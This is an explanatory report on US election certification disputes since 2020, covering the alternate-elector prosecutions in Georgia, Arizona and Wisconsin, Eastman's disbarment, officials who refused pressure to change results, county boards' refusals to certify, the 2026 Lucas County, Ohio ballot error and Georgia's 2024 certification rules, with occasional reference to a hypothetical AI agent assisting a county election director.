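In August 2023 Fani Willis, the district attorney of Fulton County, Georgia, charged Trump and 18 others, three of them alternate electors, with racketeering and related crimes. An appeals court later removed Willis over her relationship with a lawyer she had hired for the case. Her replacement, Peter Skandalakis, dropped the remaining charges in November 2025, after four defendants had pleaded guilty. No judge or jury decided whether the electors had acted in good faith. However, Skandalakis had declined in September 2024 to charge another alternate elector, Burt Jones, who had since become lieutenant governor. He found that Jones had relied on lawyers' advice and lacked criminal intent.

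In 2024 an Arizona grand jury indicted the 11 signers of the rival elector certificate, five lawyers and two former Trump aides for fraud, forgery and conspiracy. The defendants argued that the Electoral Count Act of 1887 let a state's rival slates go to Congress while the result was in dispute. In May 2025 Judge Sam Myers sent the case back to the grand jury because prosecutors had not shown the jurors the text of that Act. The text was relevant to intent, because someone who read it as the defendants did might not have thought the certificate was false. Myers did not decide whether the defendants believed their own reading.

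In June 2026, the Arizona Supreme Court refused to review Myers's order, according to the Associated Press' *Arizona Supreme Court denies prosecutor appeal* (2026). That left Attorney General Kris Mayes, a Democrat, until 19 June to obtain a new indictment. Her lawyers said they could not do it in time, so she asked Myers to dismiss the case in a way that would let her refile it. He agreed, and rejected the defendants' argument that the years of cost and stress justified ending it permanently, the Arizona Daily Star's *Arizona's fake electors case dropped* reported.

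Mayes won re-election in November 2026 and has repeatedly said she will go back to a grand jury. *Arizona's 'fake electors' seek to block future prosecution* (Riley, 2026) reports that several former defendants, including John Eastman and Trump's former chief of staff Mark Meadows, are trying to stop her. They rely on Arizona's anti-SLAPP law, which protects people from politically motivated legal action over the exercise of their constitutional rights. In 2025 Myers allowed such claims to proceed, partly because Mayes had campaigned in 2022 on prosecuting the electors, but he considered the question moot once the case ended.

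One signer, Jim Lamon, wants the Court of Appeals to make Myers answer it. Prosecutors had already dropped the charges against Lamon after he agreed to hand over emails, and they call his appeal "buyer's remorse", according to KJZZ's *Arizona appeals court considers whether 'fake electors' case was politically motivated* (2026). The court heard argument on 17 November, the latest reported step. A ruling for Lamon could bar new charges, according to KJZZ's *Arizona Court of Appeals to hear arguments in state's 'fake electors' case* (2026). Such a ruling would depend on why the state prosecuted, and would not decide whether the certificate was lawful.

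### Wisconsin: charging the advisers

Wisconsin's attorney general, Josh Kaul, a Democrat, charged none of the ten signers. James Troupis, Chesebro and Mike Roman, a Trump campaign aide, each face 11 counts of felony forgery, and each count carries up to six years in prison. Prosecutors allege that the three lied to the signers about how the campaign would use the certificate. A majority of the signers told investigators that they had not expected it to go to Congress without a court ruling in Trump's favour and had not consented to that use, according to CBS News' *Trump's 2020 Wisconsin campaign attorney, 2 aides plead not guilty*.

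On this theory, the signers' reliance on legal advice becomes evidence against the lawyers. The defence protects a client who believes an honest or mistaken lawyer, but it has little bearing on a lawyer who misleads a client. If Wisconsin's certificate had included Pennsylvania's conditional wording, Pence and everyone else could have read what the signers understood.

The defendants say they were keeping their options open in case a court ruled for Trump. Urban Milwaukee's *Trump Allies Troupis, Roman Will Stand Trial in False Electors Case* (2025) reports that Judge John Hyland found probable cause to try Troupis and Roman in December 2025, but also observed that their messages indicated the campaign had gathered the signatures as a contingency. The two findings are compatible, because a lawyer can collect signatures for a contingency and then use them even though it never occurs. Probable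 cause is a low standard, and Hyland did not decide whether the men had acted in good faith.

Urban Milwaukee's *No Recusal, No Misconduct Review In Wisconsin False Elector Forgery Case* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the Wisconsin Supreme Court turned down Troupis's misconduct complaint against the judge who first had the case. All three men pleaded not guilty in June. Troupis and Roman have asked to move the trial out of Dane County, which Trump lost by nearly 53 points. Theirs is the only one of the five prosecutions still pending in a trial court, and no trial date has been reported.

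### The pardons of November 2025

In November 2025 Trump pardoned more than 70 people over the effort to overturn the 2020 result, including Chesebro, Eastman, Giuliani, Troupis, Roman and the alternate electors. The Constitution lets a president pardon federal offences, so the pardons bar federal charges, but none of these people was facing any over the plan. The special counsel had charged only Trump, and dropped the case in late 2024 after Trump won that year's election.

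Troupis and Roman nevertheless argue that the pardon defeats one of their 11 state counts. They say casting electoral votes is a federal process, so a state cannot prosecute anyone over it and the federal pardon applies. The pardon adds little to this argument. If Wisconsin cannot prosecute anyone over casting electoral votes, the count fails even without a pardon, and if it can, the offence is a state one, which a president cannot pardon. The judge said in June that he would schedule arguments on the motion.

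A pardon does not protect a lawyer's licence either, as Eastman found five months later.

### What happened to the lawyers

Chesebro's claim that the 1887 Act allowed a "contingent" slate never went before a jury. In October 2023, as his trial was about to begin, he pleaded guilty to one felony count of conspiring to file false documents and received probation. He admitted the offence, but his plea is weak evidence of what he thought in November 2020, because people plead guilty for many reasons, including fear of a longer sentence. New York disbarred him in June 2025 because of the conviction.

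A disciplinary court held a full hearing on Eastman's good faith. The State Bar of California accused him of helping to plan the obstruction of the electoral count while knowing that he had no plausible evidence and no good-faith legal theory. Judge Yvette Roland heard 23 witnesses over 35 days and in March 2024 found him culpable on 10 of 11 counts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former Chapman law school dean, Trump attorney disbarred* (2026). Eastman had argued that he was vigorously representing a client, but Roland called his inaccurate claims "lies that cannot be justified as zealous advocacy". She relied partly on an email of 29 November 2020 in which he wrote that it would be nice to have hard evidence of the fraud, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former Trump lawyer John Eastman disbarred for trying to overturn 2020 election* (2026).

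One count concerned Eastman's theory that Pence alone could settle disputes over electoral votes, according to Legal Newsline's *Eastman to ask SCOTUS to overturn CA disbarment*, but false statements of fact were central to the case. The finding is therefore weaker authority against a lawyer who offers an equally bad legal theory but tells the truth about the facts. Roland also rejected the Bar's claim that Eastman's conduct had contributed to the violence at the Capitol, because the link was speculative.

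The California Supreme Court disbarred Eastman on 15 April 2026 without a detailed opinion. The courts below had recommended disbarment even after treating his statements as core political speech and applying strict scrutiny, the hardest test for the government to pass, according to Law & Crime's *Pro-Trump lawyer John Eastman disbarred from practicing law in California*. In September, Eastman asked the U.S. Supreme Court to review the decision on First Amendment grounds. In early November, EconoTimes' *Supreme Court Seeks Response to John Eastman's Disbarment Petition* (2026) reported that the justices had asked for a response and had not decided whether to take the case. Eastman also remains suspended in Washington, D.C., where separate proceedings continue.

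An earlier ruling, in a civil dispute over emails, deals most directly with sincere belief in a bad legal theory. The House January 6 Committee wanted messages from Eastman's university account, and he sued to keep them confidential as communications between lawyer and client. That protection does not cover communications that further a crime, so in *Eastman v. Thompson*, in March 2022, Judge David Carter, a federal judge in California, had to decide whether a crime was more likely than not. He concluded that Trump and Eastman had probably conspired to obstruct the joint session of Congress. He made this finding under a civil standard of proof, without a trial, and it convicted nobody. Carter also held that even if Trump believed the 1887 Act was unconstitutional, this gave him no licence to violate it, because someone who disagrees with a statute can ask a court to strike it down.

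### Good faith and lawfulness

Simmons had to decide what Michigan's signers had in mind when they signed. Her answer spared them a trial, but it did not turn their certificate into electoral votes, and if Pence had counted those votes, the signers' sincerity would not have made the count lawful. Similarly, the imagined county director who holds back a certificate in honest reliance on a lawyer's memo might escape punishment, but the county would still have missed its deadline. The AI agent that receives her instruction has to decide, before the deadline passes, whether the law allows the certificate to wait, and the director's good faith cannot settle that.

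## Why did officials refuse to change the 2020 results?

In late 2020, many state and local officials faced a version of the imagined agent's problem. People with apparent authority told them the law allowed them to delay, discard or replace a result, and they had only days to answer. Between the election and 6 January 2021, Donald Trump and his inner circle targeted these officials with at least 68 meetings, text messages and attempted or completed phone calls, according to *I Just Want to Find 11,780 Votes*, a chapter of the House January 6 committee's final report. No state legislature appointed Trump electors.

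The officials who refused gave four reasons: they had no power to do what Trump wanted, their oath of office forbade it, evidence of fraud was lacking, and the dispute belonged in court. Most gave more than one.

| Official | What Trump or his allies wanted | Reasons for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Brad Raffensperger, Georgia's secretary of state | "Find" 11,780 votes | The fraud data were wrong; a court had to decide |
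| Rusty Bowers, speaker of the Arizona House | Hold a hearing, then replace the electors | He had no such power; no proof arrived; his oath forbade it |
| Jake Corman and Bryan Cutler, Pennsylvania legislative leaders | Call a special session to appoint Trump electors | They had no such power; Cutler added that Trump could go to court |
| Mike Shirkey and Lee Chatfield, Michigan legislative leaders | Name Trump electors, as Chatfield understood it | They would follow Michigan law; they knew of nothing that would change the outcome |
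| Jack Sellers and Bill Gates, supervisors of Maricopa County, Arizona | Delay certification | The law required certification that day; they had no reason to doubt the count |
| William Barr, U.S. attorney general | Back the fraud claims | Investigators had found the claims false |

### No such power

Trump and Rudy Giuliani called Bowers, a Republican who had campaigned for Trump, on 22 November 2020. Giuliani wanted an official committee hearing on fraud to justify replacing Biden's electors with Trump's. In the House January 6 committee's *Interview of Russell Bowers* (2022), Bowers recalled answering that he needed two-thirds of the members to call a special session and had only "half plus one". He asked whether any legislature had ever done this, and Giuliani acknowledged that none had.

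Bowers could see that his majority fell short of the two-thirds threshold without interpreting the Constitution. Cutler similarly told Trump that Pennsylvania's legislature could reconvene only with an order from the governor and a petition from a supermajority of members. Sellers and Gates only had to check the legal deadline. The chair of the state Republican Party asked them on 20 November to delay certification, and Arizona law required the county to certify that day. In Michigan, Aaron Van Langevelde, a Republican on the state canvassing board, voted to certify. The state's Supreme Court had described county canvassing as ministerial and clerical more than a century earlier, which suggests that he had little to decide either.

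Trump's lawyers argued that these rules did not matter. The Constitution lets each legislature direct how its state appoints electors, so in their view a legislature could take that power back from the voters regardless of state law. Jenna Ellis, one of the lawyers, told Pennsylvania legislators that they could do this at any time and added, "You don't need a court to tell you that."

Officials did have to use legal judgment to answer the theory that state legislatures could appoint their own electors. On 3 December Corman, Cutler and two other Republican leaders said that doing so would violate Pennsylvania's election code and constitution, which barred changes to the rules for presidential election contests after the vote. Three days later Georgia's governor, Brian Kemp, and lieutenant governor, Geoff Duncan, said their legislature could choose electors by another method only if the state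 had been unable to vote on the date set by federal law. They predicted that the courts would immediately block any attempt.

Bowers could refuse without deciding the constitutional question, because Arizona's existing rules gave him no way to do what Giuliani wanted and no court had set those rules aside. On 4 January 2021 John Eastman urged him to hold a vote to decertify Biden's electors. When Bowers replied that he could not reconvene the legislature alone, Eastman told him to "just do it and let the court sort it out". That would have put Arizona's electors in doubt two days before Congress counted the votes, while Bowers's refusal left them in place unless a judge ruled otherwise.

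### The evidence is not there

Raffensperger mainly disputed Trump's factual claims on the recorded call of 2 January. He told Trump that "the data you have is wrong", according to CNN's *Read the full transcript of Trump’s audio call with Georgia secretary of state*. Trump claimed that about 5,000 dead people had voted, and Raffensperger said the actual number was two. His office had also counted every ballot by hand and then run a recount, and got virtually the same result each time.

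Ryan Germany, Raffensperger's general counsel, responded to other claims. He said state investigators, working with FBI agents, had spoken to everyone present at the Fulton County counting site shown in a widely shared video. In every case his office had checked, he said, the voters who had supposedly left Georgia had moved back years earlier. He added that the only shredding investigators had found was at a Cobb County office that was clearing out papers from past elections.

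Trump answered each rebuttal with another claim. He moved from dead voters to hidden ballots, shredding, machine parts, signatures and military votes, and then Kurt Hilbert, one of his lawyers, offered 24,149 supposedly illegal votes, about twice Biden's margin of 11,779. Refusing on the evidence alone takes no legal training, but an official who says only that the proof is bad invites more of it, and may seem to promise to comply if the next proof looks better.

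Bowers came close to saying that better proof would have mattered. According to HuffPost, he testified that nobody had shown him anything strong enough to tell him "You have a doubt. Deny your oath." He had asked Giuliani for names and for proof that would satisfy a judge, and said he never received any. He accepted one complaint, that a federal judge had wrongly extended Arizona's voter registration deadline, but he thought it affected too few votes to close the gap.

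Federal officials relied mostly on the evidence. Christopher Krebs led the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which joined state officials and technology vendors in calling the election "the most secure in American history", and Trump fired him. Barr questioned CISA's specialists and senior FBI officials about a claim that machines had switched votes in Antrim County, Michigan, and they traced the problem to a clerk's mistake. He told Trump this on 14 December and offered his resignation, according to ProPublica, which investigated these episodes before the 2026 midterms. Krebs and Barr had no power to certify or reject votes, but they could refuse to endorse the fraud claims on behalf of the federal government.

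Jeffrey Rosen, who followed Barr as acting attorney general, faced a similar request on 3 January. Trump wanted the Justice Department to send Georgia's leaders a letter claiming that it had "identified significant concerns" about the election there. The department's findings contradicted the letter. In testimony that the House January 6 Committee played at a hearing, Rosen's deputy, Richard Donoghue, recalled telling Trump that dozens of investigations and hundreds of interviews had not supported the major allegations.

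### A court must decide

Raffensperger's second reason was that a court should settle the dispute. He told Trump that each side submits its information "and the court then has to make a determination". Trump complained that the court had not even assigned a judge to his case. Cleta Mitchell, a lawyer helping him, said Raffensperger's office was withholding records that her side needed to check its numbers.

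Near the end of the call, Germany said his office could not share data "protected by law", according to *Trump Transcript A* (2021). Someone on the call suggested deputising Trump's lawyers so they could see the data. Germany agreed only to a meeting between the two sides' lawyers.

Mitchell had a point, because telling an opponent to go to court is less fair when the court is slow and the official holds the records. The remedy is to ask a judge to move faster or order disclosure. Trump instead asked Raffensperger to change the result himself, and suggested there was nothing wrong with announcing "that you've recalculated".

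Other officials pointed to court remedies that Trump had not used. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, noted that his certification of the result had opened a five-day period for challenges and told critics that "now is the time". Cutler asked Trump why his team had never requested a statewide recount in Pennsylvania. At the White House on 20 November, Shirkey asked Giuliani when he would file a lawsuit in Michigan and, by Shirkey's account, got no answer.

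### My oath forbids it

Bowers told Trump and Giuliani that they were asking him to break his oath to uphold the Constitution. Bowers later testified that he believes, as a tenet of his faith, that the Constitution is "divinely inspired", according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘I’ve lost my sense of security’* (2022). Ducey also cited his oath when he defended certifying Arizona's result.

But Trump's lawyers appealed to the same oath. Giuliani said legislators' oath to the Constitution sometimes required them to endure criticism and even threats, and Ellis told Arizona lawmakers they had a duty to step in. An oath to uphold the law does not settle what the law requires, and Bowers had reached a view on that separately. In his journal he wrote that the Constitution "does not say I can reverse the laws I work to uphold", according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Alone in Washington, Rusty Bowers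 tells world what happened in Arizona* (2022). His oath and his faith help explain why he kept to that view under pressure.

### What made refusal possible

Trump could fire Krebs and replace Barr, but he had no power to remove Bowers, Raffensperger or the Maricopa supervisors, who were all elected. He could only attack them in public and encourage supporters to do the same. He could remove the Justice Department's leaders, but they protected themselves by acting together. When Trump considered putting Jeffrey Clark, an official who supported his efforts, in charge of the department, many of its senior leaders said they would resign if he did, and he gave up the idea.

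Elected officials also sought support from colleagues. Bowers and the president of the Arizona Senate, Karen Fann, had agreed to talk to each other before making any commitment to the White House. Shirkey and Chatfield issued a joint statement after their meeting with Trump, and the four Pennsylvania leaders signed theirs together.

For officials who based their refusal on evidence, access to the facts mattered most. Raffensperger had the results of a hand count. Bowers knew people in the county election offices and asked them about the rumours. The Maricopa supervisors spent about two hours questioning staff on the canvass before voting unanimously to certify. Barr could call on federal specialists. But ProPublica found that nearly all of the 75 or more federal staff who helped protect the 2020 result have since left or moved to other work.

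Several officials had their own lawyers, which helped, as Corman's case shows. When Corman told Giuliani that he had no authority to call a special session, Giuliani answered that Corman must have bad lawyers. Corman put his lawyers in touch with Giuliani and Ellis, and the lawyers repeated that the plan would be illegal. Giuliani and Ellis then called Corman back and said his lawyers were "terrible". Trump soon made the same complaint, but Corman did not change his mind.

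Some officials also avoided talking to Trump and his allies. Trump tried to call Raffensperger at least 18 times before they spoke. Raffensperger thought a call was inappropriate while the campaign was suing Georgia officials, according to CBS News' *Georgia secretary of state describes call where Trump pressured him*. Clint Hickman, who chaired the Maricopa board, didn't answer calls from Giuliani or the White House, partly because the county was still in litigation.

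There is less evidence that the prospect of personal liability encouraged refusal. Trump raised it on the Georgia call to press officials to comply, warning that failing to report the supposed fraud was a crime and "a big risk to you and to Ryan, your lawyer". None of the officials quoted here gave fear of prosecution as a reason for saying no. The clearest case of legal risk changing behaviour comes from Trump's own campaign. In early January an adviser wanted to send a mass message telling supporters to press Corman and Cutler for a vote. Campaign lawyers warned that Pennsylvania's lobbying laws could expose them to prosecution or fines, so the campaign aimed a similar message at Ducey and Bowers in Arizona instead.

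### Officials who helped or wavered

Cutler signed the Pennsylvania leaders' statement on 3 December. The next day he signed a letter encouraging the state's members of Congress to object to its electoral votes on 6 January. He told the committee that he signed the letter because he wanted the state to run elections better, and that he knew of no fraud that would have changed the result. That may be true, but the letter asked for something much more drastic than better-run elections. Kim Ward, the state's Senate majority leader, said she had not been given enough time to sign it. If she had opposed it, she told the New York Times, "I'd get my house bombed tonight."

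Two Republican canvassers in Wayne County, Michigan, voted against certifying, then for it, then tried to rescind the second vote. Doug Mastriano, a Pennsylvania state senator, arranged the hotel hearing at which Ellis spoke, took colleagues to the White House and sent Trump letters about fraud. In Georgia, state senator Burt Jones campaigned for a special session. More than 100 legislators from five states signed a letter asking Mike Pence to delay the count by 12 days. Even Bowers had joined Fann in requesting an audit of Maricopa County's election software and equipment, and Trump thanked them for it.

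The best-known refusals are a small and selective sample. The January 6 committee chose Bowers and Raffensperger as witnesses because they had refused, and both described their own conduct about 18 months later. Some of the evidence doesn't depend on memory, since the Georgia call was recorded and the joint statements were written at the time. But the committee's witnesses can't show how often officials give in. The Trump campaign tried to contact more than 190 Republican legislators in Arizona, Georgia and Michigan, most of whom never had to choose because no legislature voted on replacing its electors.

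The outcome also makes some refusals look more decisive than they were. Even if Bowers had agreed to a special session, he would have lacked the two-thirds support needed to call one. By contrast, three of the five Maricopa supervisors could have stopped the county from certifying on the day the law required.

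## May a county board refuse to certify?

American courts generally treat certification as a ministerial duty, meaning that officials have no choice but to certify. If three Maricopa County supervisors had voted no in November 2020, a court would very probably have ordered the board to vote again. Boards in several states have refused to certify since then, but none has kept its county's votes out of the final result. In 2026, however, an Ohio county certified on time and named the wrong winner, which makes it a good test of whether a board should be able to wait.

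### Why courts call the duty ministerial

Courts start with the wording of the statute. Under Georgia's election code, returns "shall be certified", and under Virginia's, each electoral board "shall certify and sign" the totals. State courts generally read "shall" as an order, according to Protect Democracy. A Georgia judge did so a few weeks before the 2024 election, in a case brought by Julie Adams, a county board member, and a Virginia judge did so in *Lewis v. Lilly* the day before the election.

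The codes also set deadlines. An Ohio board must complete its canvass by the 21st day after the election, and then, under the Ohio Revised Code's *Declaration of Election Results* (2023), it "shall determine and declare" the results. If a board could wait until it felt satisfied, the deadline would mean little, and the state could not total the votes until the last county was ready. Arizona's election manual explicitly bars a county board from delaying without a court order or express statutory authority.

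Recounts and election contests also exist to settle disputes. In a contest, a judge hears evidence from both sides, while a board that refuses to certify hears only what its members choose to hear. *Election Certification Is Not Optional* (Rodriguez, Menendez and colleagues, 2024), a paper for Protect Democracy, adds that lawmakers and courts took away officials' discretion over certification because partisan officials had used it to change outcomes. On this account, an official who signs attests only that the results completely and accurately reflect the returns that other officials gave her.

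Courts generally issue mandamus orders only for ministerial duties, meaning those that leave no room for judgment. New Mexico lets any voter ask for such an order. Voters in Kalamazoo County, Michigan, and Waynesboro, Virginia, sued in 2024 because officials there had announced before the election that they would refuse to certify. If a board defied a mandamus order, the judge could hold its members in contempt or, in many states, appoint someone else to sign. Protect Democracy says that officials have so far obeyed promptly.

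### The case for refusing

An official who signs a certificate attests that the result is right, so if she must sign despite her doubts, she has to swear to something she does not believe. A signature that a court can compel also gives the public little reassurance. Many states seat members of both parties on these boards, presumably so that each side can check the other, and it is odd to set up that check and then require members to certify every result.

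In November 2026, Republicans in Boulder County, Colorado, declined to certify the midterms, saying, "Certification implies confidence, and confidence requires verification." One of them, David Brown, complained that the canvass board had to accept other people's assurances about the security of the election software. "In other words, 'trust us,'" he wrote in a statement quoted in *Local Colorado officials won't certify midterms, showing denialism's hold on GOP* (Hausmann, 2026).

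Colorado's election officials answered that Brown had misread the job. William Mast, who runs elections in Arapahoe County, told Robinson that the board verifies the accuracy of the results and that the objectors' concerns went beyond this. Amanda Gonzalez, the Jefferson County clerk and Colorado's next secretary of state, said neither party had raised concerns about the legitimacy of the results in her county. Mast's answer to Brown is a good one. If the certificate covers only the totals, a member who thinks the software is insecure can still sign it honestly. If its wording claims more than that, the legislature should change the wording.

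Colorado's rules also let canvass board members who doubt the results follow their conscience without delaying certification, as long as they are a minority. Only a majority of a county's board must sign, so the Republican member in Gunnison County could leave his or her name off the certificate.

An official who has found a particular mistake has a much better case than Brown's for refusing to certify. But certification is automatic only after the canvass, which involves judgment. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Canvass of election returns*, a board that suspects an error can subpoena precinct officials and question them under oath, and in the first days after the election it can correct defective poll books and tally sheets. The hard case is an error noticed too late to fix before the deadline.

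### Four counties that refused

In November 2020, the four-member board of canvassers in Wayne County, Michigan, deadlocked after its two Republicans, citing small mismatches in the vote tallies, voted against certifying. Within a day, under heavy public pressure and in exchange for a promised audit, the two changed their votes without court involvement. After a call from Trump, they tried to take back the second vote, but Michigan law gave them no way to do so. They could not have blocked the result for long anyway, because an uncertified county result in Michigan passes to the state board.

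Otero County, New Mexico, refused to certify its June 2022 primary because the commissioners distrusted the voting machines. Two activists, David and Erin Clements, had been touring the state with claims about the machines and had advised at least one commissioner. The secretary of state petitioned for mandamus, a court quickly granted it, and the commissioners certified by two votes to one. The commissioner who voted no later lost his office for taking part in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, not for his vote.

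Two of the three supervisors in Cochise County, Arizona, refused to certify that November, against the county attorney's advice. They objected to voting machines and early voting. Rodriguez and colleagues trace the refusal partly to rumours about ballot printers that had failed in Maricopa County, a problem that did not involve Cochise's count. The secretary of state sued, and a judge ordered the county to certify immediately. The board then certified by two votes to none. One of the supervisors who had refused voted yes, and the other did not vote. Arizona's attorney general later prosecuted the two supervisors for interfering with an election officer and conspiring to do so.

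In 2024, the commissioners of Washoe County, Nevada, refused to canvass two recounts. Nevada's secretary of state asked the state Supreme Court for a writ of mandamus, and the district attorney sent a letter that helped persuade one commissioner to switch. The board reversed its decision before the court ruled, so the justices dismissed the petition as moot.

Otero and Cochise counties certified only after a court ordered them to, Washoe did so under the threat of a court order, and Wayne gave way to public pressure. The Wayne canvassers at least cited figures from their own county, and the audit they were promised was a sensible way to investigate them. Neither Otero's commissioners nor Cochise's supervisors identified any votes to correct, so more time probably would not have helped them.

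Punishment comes too late to make a board meet its deadline, though it may deter other boards. North Carolina's state election board removed two members of the Surry County board in 2023 after they had protested the certification of the 2022 election. All of Arizona's counties certified without trouble in 2026, and the Cochise prosecutions may be part of the reason. But Hausmann notes that election denial seemed to fade in most places that season, so the prosecutions can't be the only reason.

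The usual figure for refusals comes from Rodriguez and colleagues, who found incidents in at least 21 counties across eight states between November 2020 and March 2024. Their examples include officials who were outvoted or only threatened to refuse, so fewer boards must have actually withheld certification. The count also predates Washoe. Protect Democracy, which campaigns against such refusals, wrote in 2026 that dozens of local officials had refused or threatened to refuse after the 2020 election, but it does not name them all. Even at the higher figure, refusals are rare in a country with more than 3,000 counties, most of which certify several elections in a four-year cycle.

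### The 2026 midterms

No Arizona county refused to certify in 2026, and Michigan's state board voted unanimously to certify. Patrick Colbeck, who wanted the Michigan board to wait, argued that "you can't rule out" a fault until somebody has inspected the machines. That is true of every election, so a board that accepted his argument could never certify without a new inspection. Mary Ellen Gurewitz, the board's vice chair, replied that she and her colleagues had confidence in the machines they had certified.

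Utah's board also voted unanimously. The Republicans who had asked for a delay there wanted even the ballots' paper stock investigated. Lieutenant Governor Deidre Henderson said the board had "no other statutory duty" beyond computing the vote, according to KSL's *Utah board votes unanimously to certify the midterm election results*. She said several other Republican secretaries of state had received similar requests.

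The refusals came from the six Colorado counties, and some of those who refused gave even less of a reason than Brown. Rich Wyatt in Jefferson County said he could not get an answer to a question, but did not say what the question was. Robert Downey in Arapahoe County gave no public reason. Members of Colorado canvass boards had also refused in 2023 and 2024, which suggests that refusing can become a habit when it has no effect and carries no penalty.

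Parties other than the county boards also went to court to stop certification. In October the Justice Department sued to prevent Alaska from certifying its election if Mary Peltola, the Democratic Senate candidate, won. Talking Points Memo wrote before the election that the suit was widely expected to fail, and no order blocking certification had been reported by early December. In Texas the Republican Party asked a court to block certification, and a Trump-appointed judge threw the case out, according to a headline on Democracy Docket, a voting-rights news site.

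### Lucas County, Ohio

Defenders of the ministerial rule say that boards can safely certify on time because other procedures catch real errors. Lucas County, which includes Toledo, is a test of that claim.

Early voting in Ohio opened on 6 October 2026. *Ohio county explains how 2,500 uncounted ballots flipped closely watched state House race* (Knutson, 2026) reports that about two days later, staff noticed a question about a library levy in Swanton on the ballot in a precinct outside the library's district. To fix this, they had to rebuild the election database. They saved the existing results on removable storage devices and switched to the new database, but never imported the saved results. The votes on 2,567 ballots were therefore missing from the election night totals and from the results that the county board certified on 23 November, a day before the legal deadline.

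The certified totals made Edward Schimmel, a Republican, the winner of the 44th Ohio House district by 40 votes, close enough for an automatic recount. While preparing for the recount, staff found that they had thousands more paper ballots than counted votes. On 1 December the board voted to amend and recertify its results, which put Schimmel's Democratic opponent, David Fournier, ahead by 27,363 votes to 27,051. Townhall (2026), a conservative site, published much of the board's release.

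Schimmel told Blaze Media that he struggled to see how it could be legal to amend certified results. The Ohio Revised Code bars amendments only after the canvass becomes final. A board has to finish its canvass by the 21st day after the election, but the canvass becomes final on the 81st, which for this election is 23 January 2027. Ohio can therefore hold its boards to a strict deadline and still let them correct mistakes.

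Schimmel had also used another of the separate procedures. *Ohio election flips to Democrat after officials find uncounted ballots* (Carbonaro, 2026) reported that he sued on 16 November to exclude provisional ballots from voters who had moved to the county without updating their registration. The board certified on schedule while the suit was pending. The Ohio Supreme Court dismissed the suit the next day on technical grounds, without deciding whether those ballots should have counted.

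The county corrected its error eight days after certifying, and the certificate did not prevent the correction. But it was lucky that the margin was narrow enough for an automatic recount. The omitted ballots moved the margin by 352 votes, so if Schimmel had led by 330, he would still have been the wrong winner, but his lead would have been too wide to trigger one. The state's post-election audit might still have exposed the surplus ballots. Ohio's secretary of state, the Republican Frank LaRose, said that the safeguards had worked as intended. His elected successor, the Democrat Allison Russo, said the mistake pointed to failures "across multiple levels of review and oversight", according to WVXU's *Discovery of thousands of ballots in Lucas County sparks calls for investigation* (2026). They can both be right, since the recount process did catch the mistake but the canvass should have caught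 it earlier.

A power to refuse certification probably would not have helped. No board member is reported to have questioned the totals before 23 November. A general distrust of machines would not have led a member to the error, because the scanners had read the ballots and the staff had then left out the results. Comparing the number of ballots with the number of votes exposed the gap, and that comparison belongs in the canvass. The board acknowledged this when it said that it should have found the error before certifying.

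But if a member had noticed the gap on the morning of 24 November, hours before the deadline, she would have had a better reason to refuse than anyone in Wayne, Otero or Cochise. If staff could import the missing results that day, the board should have had them do it and then certified the right totals. If they couldn't, the board could have certified on time, announced the gap and amended the results afterwards. Its members would then have signed a certificate they knew to be wrong, which is a real drawback even if they say so publicly and correct it within a few days.

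Certifying a count that contains an error would be riskier where the law leaves less time to amend it. Ohio's secretary of state can close the amendment window early if federal law requires it, and in a presidential year the deadline for certifying electors could require it. In 2024 that deadline was 11 December, so a county that found such an error on 1 December would have had ten days. In a state that doesn't let a board amend its results at all, Fournier would have needed a recount or a successful contest. Whether errors can wait until after certification therefore depends on each state's procedures for correcting them.

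Correction also depends on the paper ballots. Schimmel asked how anyone could know that nobody had tampered with them in the nearly two months before they were found. The question is fair, and the county's statement that they stayed in secure storage does not settle it. The board has approved an independent review that will examine the chain of custody. A recount began on 3 December, with observers from both parties and LaRose's office, and was due to finish the next day, according to WPXI's *Recount begins in Ohio county*.

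The AI agent in the imagined county could compare the number of ballots with the number of votes before drafting the certificate. A gap of 2,567 would be a reason to alert the whole board immediately, but the director's memo about inspecting the machines does not identify any gap.

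## How have states changed certification rules since 2020?

The officials who refused to certify in Otero and Cochise counties defied their own states' election authorities. In Georgia in 2024, however, the State Election Board, which makes rules for county officials, seemed to side with those who wanted to wait. It told county officials to conduct a "reasonable inquiry" before certifying. Georgia's courts struck down that rule, but the legal question was harder than any raised by the refusals in the last section. Since 2020, other states have made the duty to certify harder to evade or changed who appoints the boards that enforce it.

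### Georgia's new rules

Georgia's legislature created the State Election Board in 1964 and let it make rules for fair, legal and orderly elections, as long as they were "consistent with law". By 2024 three of its five members were allies of Donald Trump, who praised them at a rally in Atlanta.

The dispute over certification had already begun in Fulton County, which includes most of Atlanta. Julie Adams, a Republican on the county election board, abstained in May 2024 when her colleagues certified the primary. She cited "discrepancies" and sued for more records, according to the Brennan Center.

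On 6 August the three Trump allies adopted the Reasonable Inquiry Rule. It defined certifying as attesting, "after reasonable inquiry", that the count was complete and accurate. The Examination Rule let county board members look at "all election related documentation" before they certified. On 20 September the board voted 3–2 for the Hand Count Rule. After voting ended, three poll officers at each polling place would each count the paper ballots, but not the votes on them, and compare the number with the scanner's total.

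The board said the hand count would make the process "secure, transparent, and accurate", according to JURIST's *Georgia judge temporarily suspends hand-counting ballots rule* (2024). The Republican National Committee joined the litigation to defend the rules. In its *RNC GOP Trial Brief* (2024), the committee argued that the first rule defined a word the election code had left undefined, and that the second affirmed county officials' existing duty to examine documents.

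Critics objected that the state board had put no limit on a "reasonable inquiry". The Brennan Center acknowledged that a county board could miss the deadline only by majority vote, but warned that more election deniers now sat on those boards. Georgia's attorney general and secretary of state, both Republicans, questioned whether the new rules were legal, according to the Cobb County Courier's *Cobb elections board issues statement on judge's suspension of controversial Hand Count* (2024). In WABE's *Georgia judges counter GOP-led state election board on certification and hand counts*, local officials said that tired or careless hand counters could create discrepancies where none existed, and that the change came too late. Cobb County alone would have had to prepare staff in 148 precincts.

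Some of the opposition came from conservatives. Scot Turner, a former Republican legislator, led the main lawsuit through his group, Eternal Vigilance Action. He opposed letting an agency "act with the force of law" (Washington Examiner, *Georgia Supreme Court restricts what voting rules state election board can create*).

In court, the rules' official defenders denied that the rules let anyone refuse to certify. The State of Georgia (2024) wrote in its pre-trial brief that everyone in the case, including the board, agreed that the rules must not be read to change a county official's duty. The board also admitted in its answer to a separate suit that the law set a deadline. The challengers in that suit replied in their *Petitioners' Trial Brief* (2024) that the rules' drafters had assumed county boards could delay or decline certification. If the state's lawyers were right, the inquiry rule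 changed very little, but a county official reading it in November would not have had their brief to consult.

### Adams v. Fulton County

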